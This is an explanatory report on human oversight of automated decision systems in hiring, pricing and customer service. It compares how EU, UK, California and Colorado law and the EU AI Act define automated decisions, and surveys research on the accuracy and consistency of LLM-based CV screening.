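# Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in Hiring, Pricing and Customer Communication

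## How firms automate decisions, and what human oversight means

Human oversight of automated decisions means the arrangements through which people check, correct and answer for decisions that software makes or shapes. Firms use such software to sort job applicants, monitor and discipline workers, set prices and reply to customers. Software that scores, ranks, classifies, recommends or decides about a person is generally called an automated decision system, though some laws call it automated decision-making technology (ADMT). It need not involve machine learning. For example, a points formula in a spreadsheet qualifies if its total determines who gets an interview.

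The developer is the firm that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the firm that uses it on applicants, workers or customers. Law and research in this area focus on consequential decisions, which seriously affect someone's job, income, housing, credit or access to a service. Rejecting a job applicant is one of the clearest examples, though the full list varies by law.

### One application, from form to appeal

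Between March 2025 and January 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), talked to more than 30 employers about how they automate recruitment. It published the results in *Recruitment rewired*. The *Key findings* chapter includes the example of a company whose yearly scheme for apprentices and graduates draws around 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

The applicant fills in a form, uploads a CV or answers a chatbot. Early in the process, they answer a few yes-or-no questions, known in the trade as "kill questions", about things like the legal right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application. The remaining applicants take an assessment, which at this company measures personality traits it wants in the role. Other employers score CVs, written answers, behaviour games or transcripts of video interviews.

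The software then turns this material into a score. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a common type, the "fit" score. The recruiter sets weights for traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and an algorithm rates each candidate against them. The hiring manager may see a number, a rank, or just a red, amber or green rating.

The next step is a cut-off. In the simplest case, the employer sets a threshold and the system may reject anyone below it before a recruiter has looked, as the ICO explains to applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). If the employer instead takes the top few hundred from a ranking, the cut-off depends on the competition, so the same answers can succeed one year and fail in another with more applicants. A cut-off can also arise without anyone choosing it. In one ICO case study, a manager was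 trained to review every score but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, opens some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red rating therefore works as an automatic threshold, even though a person clicks to reject. The ICO treats that rejection as solely automated, which is a legal category with its own tests.

The next stage is the action, which is an invitation to interview or a rejection. The employer should also tell the applicant if software made the decision, but most of the privacy information that the ICO reviewed was too general for candidates to learn much from it. The last stage is the appeal, in which a rejected applicant can ask how the employer reached the decision, give their side and ask for a person to look again. Many of the employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision, but applicants have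 less reason to use them if they don't know that software rejected them.

### How a price or a chat reply differs

Hiring decisions don't have to be made within a second, so a person can review each one before it takes effect if the employer will pay for the time. A mistaken rejection is hard to undo, because the job may be gone once someone else has signed the contract.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (OECD, 2025) explains that a pricing algorithm may combine data on prices, sales volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness, forecast demand, estimate how different prices would affect revenue or profit, and apply the best one. Changing a price online costs almost nothing, so firms do it often. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026), an article for the Bank of England, reports that about 15% of UK hotel room rates changed at least once a month in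 2005 and roughly 80% do now. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026) cites 2019 research that found US retail prices stayed fixed for roughly half as long as they had a decade earlier.

No manager can approve each of those price changes. If the firm notices a wrong price, it can easily correct it for the next shopper and can refund people who overpaid. It is much harder to compensate a shopper who saw a high price and left. In personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, a firm uses data about a person or group to set their price. A shopper who leaves may then never learn that other people saw a different price.

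Customer communication is just as fast, but the stakes vary from one message to the next. Most of an automated agent's messages are trivial, such as those giving opening hours or a parcel's location. But a customer who is wrongly told that a ticket is refundable may buy it because of that answer. Even if the firm sends a correction within a minute of spotting the error, the customer has already spent the money. The firm can decide in advance which cases the agent must escalate, meaning pass to a person.

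### How widely firms use these systems

Official estimates of how many firms use AI are lower than those in headlines. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in the US Census Bureau's business survey used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure is 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because very large firms use AI more. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, a response rate of only around 10%.

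*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports on a survey of 15 business functions, including human resources and customer service. Among firms that used AI, the most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Therefore, at most 41% of AI-using firms, or about 7% of all US firms, used it in human resources, and the same limit applies to customer service.

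Surveys of HR staff give higher figures for AI use in hiring. SHRM (2026), the American professional body for HR staff, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. That includes writing job adverts and scheduling interviews, so the share that use it to screen applicants is presumably smaller. AI adoption reached 60% among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, which handle applications by the thousand.

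Vendors report much higher figures. *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, which sells a CV builder. Zinc, a background-checking platform cited by the ICO, surveyed 1,000 HR and talent professionals in the UK and reported that 37% automated rejections entirely. Both companies have products to sell, but some of the gap probably comes from whom they asked and how. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has compared surveys of general AI use. Its own figure for June 2026 is 35% of businesses with ten or more employees, while a survey of senior executives gave 71%. The ONS attributes the difference partly to measurement, because executives count AI use anywhere in the firm, whereas lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular departments.

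The Bank of England surveyed more than 1,600 UK firms about pricing over the three months to January 2026. Lombardelli and Patel report that 21% used market-responsive pricing, in which algorithms, some of which involve AI, adjust prices to data on demand, capacity or competitors. Firms expected this share to reach 31% within a year. Personalised pricing was common in all the sectors they looked at, mostly in simple forms such as loyalty cards.

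Customer communication has the least evidence of the three areas. Besides the American upper limit of 7%, the closest official figure is from the ONS, which found that 18% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, for any purpose.

Software for managing existing staff is much more widespread, though the definition is loose. In an OECD survey, 90% of US managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

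None of these surveys shows who makes the decisions. Two-thirds of the AI-using firms in the Census survey said they used it only to augment tasks, but firms may misjudge how automated their decisions are. Most of the employers who spoke to the ICO believed that their tools only supported decisions, yet the ICO concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated ones.

### Why firms automate, and why people want a person involved

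Reading 10,000 applications at five minutes each takes more than 830 hours, or nearly five months of one recruiter's working time. Cost and speed explain most of the appeal of automation. Employers told the ICO that they hired faster, that candidates did better in the final stages, and that staff stayed longer, but the ICO did not study outcomes itself.

OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) lists consistency, along with objectivity and efficiency, among the potential gains of handing managers' tasks to software. A fixed scoring rule gives identical answers the same score, while a recruiter who has read hundreds of CVs that week may not. The rule also applies its flaws consistently, so a badly chosen weight harms every applicant who lacks the feature it rewards, whereas one recruiter's bad habit harms only the applicants that recruiter reviews.

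People want a person involved partly to catch such errors, and partly because software can weigh only the data it receives. A two-year gap on a CV looks the same whether the applicant was idle or nursing a parent. Someone also has to be answerable for the decision. The concerns of managers surveyed for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* included unclear accountability and difficulty following the tools' logic.

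Adding a reviewer does not by itself solve this problem. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe the position of workers who take the blame when a system fails. Khan also notes that some critics dismiss the human in the loop as "procedural theater". The criticism is fair wherever the reviewer lacks the time, the training or the right to reject the system's output. Employers also have a reason to keep reviews short. Firms buy these tools to reduce human labour, as the ICO points out, and time spent on careful review reduces that saving.

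### Prior review, appeal and system-level oversight

Prior review means a person checks the system's output before the decision takes effect. An override is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the output. In one example that the ICO accepts as meaningful review, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, with other material such as CVs available, and then decides on each candidate. Such review can stop a mistake before it harms anyone, but not if the case never reaches the reviewer or the reviewer accepts the bad output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite other available evidence that should have raised doubt. Experiments can measure how strong this bias is among real reviewers.

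In an appeal, a person reconsiders a decision at the request of someone it affects. The main advantage is that this person can provide new information, such as the reason for a gap on their CV. But people appeal only if they know there is something to contest and think it worth the effort, and the appeal may come after the job has been filled. Appeals are also one-sided, because an applicant whom the system let through by mistake or a customer who got too large a discount has no reason to complain.

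In system-level oversight, people set the system's rules and limits, watch its results, and change or stop it when something looks wrong, but they do not review individual decisions. Khan describes workers who only monitor an automated flow as "on" the loop, whereas a reviewer of each case would be "in" it. System-level oversight is the main form available for prices and chat replies before any harm occurs. It is suited to catching errors that form a pattern, such as a sudden drop in the pass rate of applicants with foreign degrees, or a price above a ceiling that the firm has set. It misses an error about a single applicant with an unusual history, because one case barely changes the average. The ICO does not count designing and configuring a scoring tool as involvement in the tool's decisions, because that work takes place long before anyone applies.

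### A worked example with 1,000 applicants

Screening tools make two kinds of error. They reject some applicants who meet the standard (false rejections) and advance some who do not (false acceptances). Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them are qualified, and the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 160 | 80 | 240 |
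| Rejected | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool makes 120 errors, 40 false rejections and 80 false acceptances, so its error rate is 12%. That is less impressive than it may sound, because a tool that rejected everybody would have an error rate of 20%.

Suppose a recruiter then reads the 240 files that the tool advanced. Of those applicants, 80 are unqualified, and a flawless recruiter would remove them all. The error rate of the whole process would fall to 4%, and the employer might well report that human review had cut errors by two-thirds. But the 40 qualified applicants whom the tool rejected, one in five of all the qualified applicants, would still be rejected, because their files are among the 760 that the recruiter doesn't read.

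Someone has to review rejected applications to find the 40 qualified people among them. A random sample of 100 rejections would contain about five qualified people, enough to show that the tool has a problem and roughly estimate its size, but the reviewer would find only those five. Reading the files just below the cut-off would probably find more qualified people per hour, if the score is related to applicants' qualifications, but it would skew the estimate. Appeals help only the applicants who make them. If one in ten rejected applicants appealed, regardless of merit, the reviewer would get 76 files, with about four qualified people among them. Lowering the cut-off would let more of the 40 through but also give the recruiter more unqualified applicants to review.

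The example is also simpler than real hiring because it treats applicants' qualifications as known. An employer can identify false acceptances over time by seeing how its recruits perform, but it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done, so most false rejections stay hidden.

### Comparing groups

Error rates for the whole pool can hide differences between groups of applicants. The usual first check is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. That is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US federal agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below the threshold suggests that a selection method may be working against a group.

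A gap between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign, not proof of discrimination. If each group has ten applicants, rates of 30% and 20% mean that the employer selected three people from one group and two from the other, and one more selection from the second group would close the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance is a poor explanation for the same rates, but the employer may still be able to show that the tool measures something the job requires.

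A good impact ratio doesn't prove much either. Suppose the 1,000 applicants from the worked example are split into two groups of 500, each with 100 qualified people, and the tool advances 120 from each group. The impact ratio is 1. But if those advanced include 90 qualified applicants from the first group and only 70 from the second, the tool has wrongly rejected 10 qualified people in the first group and 30 in the second. Someone who looked only at selection rates would not notice this difference.

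## When the law treats a decision as automated

Laws on automated decisions give people rights such as notice, an explanation or an appeal, but only if the decision counts as automated. That usually depends on what a person did between the system's output and the result. The EU, the UK, California and Colorado each define this differently, and the EU's AI Act adds a further test. The same hiring process can therefore fall under some of these laws but not others.

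Suppose 200 people apply for one job and software ranks them. A recruiter looks at the ranked list, interviews the top ten and hires one. The other 190 applicants are rejected because of their ranking, without the recruiter considering them individually. The laws differ mostly on whether a decision counts as automated for the nine interviewees who were rejected after someone had met them.

### The EU's test: "solely" automated

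Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The preamble's examples include "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents.

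Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision can count as "solely" automated even if a person presses the button. The guidelines warn firms against "fabricating human involvement". They state that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

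The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff's part in the decisions was more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied. In the Ola case, the court also applied Article 22 to automated profiling of drivers, including scores for the probability of fraud. The Uber ruling matters for hiring because an employer that relies on human involvement to stay outside Article 22 needs evidence of what the person did, and showing that it has a review team is not enough.

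A firm might also try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave only a general outline, arguing that the calculation was a trade secret and that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

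The court held that the score could itself be the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability about a person, and that calculation was automated. The score also had a significant effect, because the referring German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The court therefore concluded that Article 22 covers the agency's scoring if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

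The court did not define "strongly". The ruling clearly covers a bank that almost always follows the score, but it is much harder to say whether it covers an employer that combines a vendor's rating with interviews and references. Hiring software also tends to have a different legal set-up, because the developer often processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf. The ruling's main effect on hiring is probably to make it harder to argue that a score merely prepares for a human decision when the human nearly always follows it.

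In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions. A firm could rely on the contract condition even if a person could have made the same decision. This would matter to large recruiters. The 2018 guidelines already accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist, but one with 200 applications would struggle to show the same need. Because the proposal would keep the word "solely", it would change what firms may do with automated decisions more than which decisions count as automated. The proposal is separate from the amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, and does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

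### The UK's test: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the firm reached the decision through profiling. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work.

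The Act therefore puts into statute roughly the meaning that European regulators and the Amsterdam court had already given to "solely". It does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but the ICO's examples cover much of this, such as the manager whose glance at red-rated candidates did not count.

The larger change is in the rules for decisions that are covered. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions unless one of its exceptions applies. In the UK, firms may now generally make them if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A UK employer that automates its shortlist therefore has less to gain from denying it than an employer in France or Germany. But it first has to recognise that the shortlist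 is automated, and many of the employers the ICO spoke to had not.

### California's test: replacing the human decision

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls this a relatively high bar, because "substantially replace" means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

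The rules also define human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, there is no human involvement. A recruiter fails if she has never learned what a "fit" score of 72 means, even if she reads every CV and can overrule the software. An experienced recruiter who understands the score also fails if she looks at nothing else. The conditions set no minimum time per applicant or rate of overrides, so it is arguable whether a recruiter who opens each CV for a few seconds meets them.

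California's 2024 draft set a much broader test, which also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a key factor. The regulator dropped that wording in 2025, after strong objections from businesses. The rules apply only to businesses that California's privacy law covers, so many smaller firms are exempt. That law covers a business that meets any one of the thresholds Zweifel-Keegan lists: annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

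### Colorado's test: material influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI that makes a consequential decision or is "a substantial factor" in making one. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 after a delay, but Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May. The new law drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*. It focuses on telling people about the technology and on what they can do after an adverse decision.

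The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), starts from a wide definition. ADMT is technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The law's duties apply if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which requires both of the following:

- the output is "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, in making the decision;
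- the output affects the outcome, for instance by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. Neither do tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, or spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. The new test is narrower than the 2024 one in at least one respect, because it requires that the output affect the outcome, while the old law required only that the output could alter it.

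It is hard to know whether a score affected a decision, because the evidence is partly what the recruiter was thinking. The legislature therefore let the state's attorney general set presumptions, which are default conclusions that stand unless the employer produces evidence against them.

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes their main provisions. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if it consists of something like a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". In practice, a recruiter who sees the score triggers the presumption. Several kinds of evidence can help to rebut it:

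- the decision-maker independently reviewed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output";
- the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for that review;
- the decision-maker had the authority and the subject expertise to carry it out;
- the employer's decision was inconsistent with the output.

In an example from the rules that is close to the ranked-list case, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager considers only the ranking and picks whoever came first, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

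Earlier drafts worked differently. The attorney general's August proposal offered two alternative standards for judging the independence of the human decision. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, firms would find Standard No. 2 easier to satisfy. The October draft used that standard. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

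Both drafts raised the presumption only if the output was also consistent with the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gave the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. In the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, this agreement no longer seems to be needed. Instead, an employer that departs from the ranking must raise that as part of its rebuttal.

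The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a court has suspended enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. On 3 December Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final. Unlike California, Colorado has no exemption for small businesses.

### The EU AI Act's test: what the system is for

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI as a product. Coverage depends mainly on what the developer intends a system to be used for, so a firm can often tell whether the law applies before anyone uses the system on an applicant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. It also includes AI that makes decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates their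 performance.

The Act makes an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Unlike Colorado's similarly worded test, this exception applies only if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify.

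Software that ranks job candidates would be high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, and predicting from personal data which applicants will do well in a job is profiling. Adding a recruiter does not exempt the employer, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Avoiding specialist hiring software does not necessarily help either. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may take on the developer's duties as well as its own, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose.

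The AI Act is also narrower than the GDPR in that it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A simple points formula written by a manager is generally not AI under the Act, even if an employer uses it to reject hundreds of people. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to the formula, because automated processing need not involve AI.

The employment duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, so a European employer that ranks applicants today is subject to Article 22 but not yet to the high-risk rules.

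### The ranked list under each law

The five tests give the following results for the 199 people who did not get the job, assuming that the interviews were genuine and that the recruiter knew how to use the ranking and was free to depart from it.

| Law | 190 people never interviewed | Nine people interviewed and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Not covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | Covered | Not covered |
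| California's ADMT rules | Probably covered, if the employer is large enough | Not covered |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered | Covered |

The recruiter's presence makes little difference for the 190. All of them, from candidate 11 to candidate 200, were rejected because of their rank, and nobody weighed anything else about them. The result under California law is slightly less certain because the recruiter did review the list. An employer could argue that no other information was relevant, but that would be hard to maintain with 190 unread CVs on file.

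The nine candidates rejected after interviews had a chance to change the recruiter's mind, so the GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules would not normally treat their rejections as automated. But if the interviews were a formality, for example because the recruiter always hired the top-ranked candidate after a ten-minute chat, a court might well conclude that the ranking had determined the result. Colorado, by contrast, assumes that the ranks materially influenced the result because the recruiter saw them, so the employer needs interview notes or similar evidence to show that they didn't.

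Now suppose the recruiter opens all 190 remaining files before rejecting anyone. At five minutes each, the review takes about 16 hours and could move the whole process outside Article 22, the UK Act's rules on solely automated decisions and California's ADMT rules. At 20 seconds each, it takes just over an hour. The ICO would be unlikely to accept the faster review as meaningful, and Colorado's rules explicitly mention time, but either review would leave a log of a person opening every file.

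Software usually handles prices and customer-service messages without human involvement, but they fall outside these laws more often than hiring does because most have too small an effect on the person. European regulators accept that a personalised price can trigger Article 22 if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product, but a slightly more expensive hotel room is unlikely to do so. Under Colorado's 2026 law, a differentiated price counts only if it is likely to limit access to a listed field such as housing, lending or insurance. The law also excludes customer-service triage, as well as general chat tools that aren't intended for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid that use. The AI Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary retail pricing.

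### What each test encourages firms to do

Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules, a firm can leave the law's scope by adding a reviewer. This is a good incentive if the review is real, because applicants get a person's judgement instead of paperwork about a machine's. But the firm saves most by making the review just good enough to pass. In the ranked-list case, a careful review took about 15 more hours of a recruiter's time than a hasty one for a single vacancy. A regulator can detect that difference only by examining how the recruiter works, and a firm that considers itself outside the law has no reason to invite an inspection.

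California's conditions at least give firms a reason to train reviewers, since a reviewer who cannot interpret the score does not count as human involvement. The consequences of automating a decision are milder in the UK, so firms there have less reason to fake human review, but also less reason to add genuine review, because they may automate the decision and deal with complaints afterwards.

Colorado's presumption mainly gives employers a reason to keep records. A careful recruiter with no notes is in a worse position than an equally careful one who wrote down why each finalist succeeded or failed. Given what counts as rebuttal evidence, employers may also be tempted to depart from the ranking occasionally, even when it was right, to build a record of independence.

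An employer could instead hide the scores until the recruiter has decided, which would remove the usual trigger for the presumption and probably make the recruiter more independent. This wouldn't work if the software had already removed most applicants, because constraining the recruiter's choice also counts as influence under the statute.

Some firms will redesign their tools so that the law does not cover them. Proskauer, a law firm, advises employers to consider changes that would ensure their tools do not materially influence consequential decisions. An employer could, for example, replace the match score with a written summary of each CV, since Colorado exempts tools that only summarise. A summary would give the recruiter more to consider than a number does, but leaving out an applicant's best qualification can lead to rejection just as a low score can.

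The AI Act removes the reward for adding a reviewer in name only, at least for tools that rank people. Developers still have an incentive to describe a product's purpose as narrowly as they can, for example as preparing files for a recruiter. An employer that reviews applications more carefully than the law requires gets no relief under the Act.

### The argument over how broad the test should be

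Business groups want coverage limited to decisions that software effectively makes. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told Colorado that its "non-de minimis factor" threshold is much lower than California's. It also said the law's broad language could disrupt routine business and leave firms with conflicting duties in different states. Such a conflict could arise with the nine interviewees. An employer with offices in Denver and Los Angeles could run identical interviews in both cities but need evidence to stay outside the law in only one.

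Crenshaw also objected that Colorado's October draft confused correlation with causation, and simple arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a tool and a recruiter each judge 90% of applicants correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right about 81% of applicants and both wrong about 1%, so they will agree on 82% even if the recruiter ignores the tool. The October draft would have applied the presumption to all of those decisions if the recruiter had seen the output. Crenshaw argued that this penalised accuracy and weakened the incentive to have a person review the output.

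However, agreement could just as easily mean that the recruiter copied the tool, and an applicant cannot tell copying from careful review. The employer has the interview notes and system logs and can question the recruiter, which is a good reason to make the employer produce the evidence. The adopted rules let an employer rebut the presumption with a documented review. This disadvantages employers that review carefully but keep poor records, which may include many small firms.

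Crenshaw also asked Colorado to exclude fixed eligibility checks and cut-offs, arguing that these tools only apply criteria chosen by people. This argument is weaker because, although a person may have chosen the cut-off, nobody considers the applicants who fall below it, so their rejection is fully automated. It would also be odd to exempt a crude threshold but regulate a ranking that a recruiter discusses with colleagues.

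By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Colorado to strengthen its rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. The argument for a broad test is that a score can influence a decision without determining it. A recruiter who sees that a candidate ranks ninth may interview them more sceptically, perhaps without either of them noticing. Exempting the decision because an interview took place means assuming that the interviewer corrected for the score, which is what an outsider would want to check.

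A narrow test also leaves firms to judge whether the law covers them, which can make compliance hard to check. Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish bias audits of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase the city's rules interpret narrowly. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13 (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). Some of the others surely used no such tool, and some may have broken the law. The researchers could not tell which, because an employer that decides its tool isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything, even its reason.

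A broad test has the opposite weakness. If nearly every employer that shows a recruiter a score must send a notice, applicants will receive many notices about scores that made no difference, and may stop reading them. Colorado's rebuttable presumption is meant to avoid both problems, but it too relies on employers to assess their own evidence. An employer that concludes it has rebutted the presumption will not send a notice to the rejected applicant, who might otherwise have challenged the decision.

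## How often hiring tools get it wrong

Notices and appeals matter more to rejected applicants if the tool that rejected them is often wrong. Nobody can give a general error rate for hiring tools, because employers almost never learn how the people they turned down would have done in the job. Researchers have measured three narrower things: how well a tool's scores predict job performance, whether the same CV gets the same result each time, and whether the tool treats groups of applicants differently. Success on one doesn't imply success on the others. For example, a tool that rejected everyone living more than ten miles away would be consistent and might treat men and women alike, but it wouldn't help an employer find good accountants.

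### Why rejected applicants hide the errors

Suppose an employer hires 100 people with the help of a screening tool, and 90 of them do well. The developer might advertise 90% accuracy, but that figure doesn't count the capable people the tool turned away, whether there were 20 or 2,000.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is a known outcome used to train or test a model, such as a job offer or a performance rating. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of CV-screening algorithms, used records with demographic data on every applicant but outcomes only for those interviewed. When an algorithm picked someone the recruiters had passed over, the records could not show whether that choice was right.

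Past hires are also a biased sample, which can lower or raise an algorithm's ratings of a group. Recruiters see things that never reach the dataset, such as how a candidate came across in an interview. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains that an algorithm trained only on the people recruiters selected can underestimate how well women would perform relative to men. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes the opposite effect. If a manager holds Black applicants to a higher standard, the few who are hired tend to be better than their CVs suggest. An algorithm trained on their results will then rate Black applicants more highly, and this correction grows with the manager's bias.

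Better statistics can only partly make up for not knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), comparing an algorithm with human decision-makers may give only a range of possible answers if the people had information that the records lack. Getting a single answer requires assuming that, among applicants with the same recorded data, selection was unrelated to how they would have performed, which is hard to believe of hiring. An employer could find out by hiring a random sample of the people its tool rejected, but few would pay to do so.

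### Picking the better CV

Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the CVs themselves, so that they know which candidate is better qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from 186 real job descriptions. For each, they generated a CV that met exactly the required qualifications, then made a stronger version by adding preferred qualifications and a weaker one by removing required ones. The stronger candidate in each pair therefore had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

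The researchers gave the pairs to nine large language models. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Many of the others scored below 95%, and all were less accurate when the two CVs were more alike. Larger and newer models did better, so the models of late 2026 may well make fewer mistakes. The researchers also tested pairs with equal qualifications, where the right response was to choose neither. The models did not do this reliably, so something irrelevant was deciding some of the ties.

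This test is easier than real screening, where one candidate may have more experience and the other a better degree. It also assumes every CV is true. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied applicants for a junior software job who had completed an interview conducted by AI. About 21% had listed at least one required skill in which the interview found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the transcripts agreed with the AI on 96% of the skill ratings. A model that read those CVs without error would still have advanced people who lacked skills they claimed.

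### The same CV, a different answer

Consistency is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing how good the applicant is. If a tool passes a CV on Monday and fails the same CV on Tuesday, one of the results is wrong.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. When they asked a model which of two CVs was better, its answer depended significantly on which CV came first. Numerical scores generally separated stronger from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did. An employer can remove the error caused by CV order by having each CV scored separately.

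Models also disagree with each other. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three OpenAI models reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs. If each CV has one correct result, at least one model was wrong each time they disagreed, so their average error rate is at least 13%. It could be much higher, because all three could also be wrong when they agree. The study used the models to simulate recruiters who disagree, so the 39% does not measure how often real recruiters disagree.

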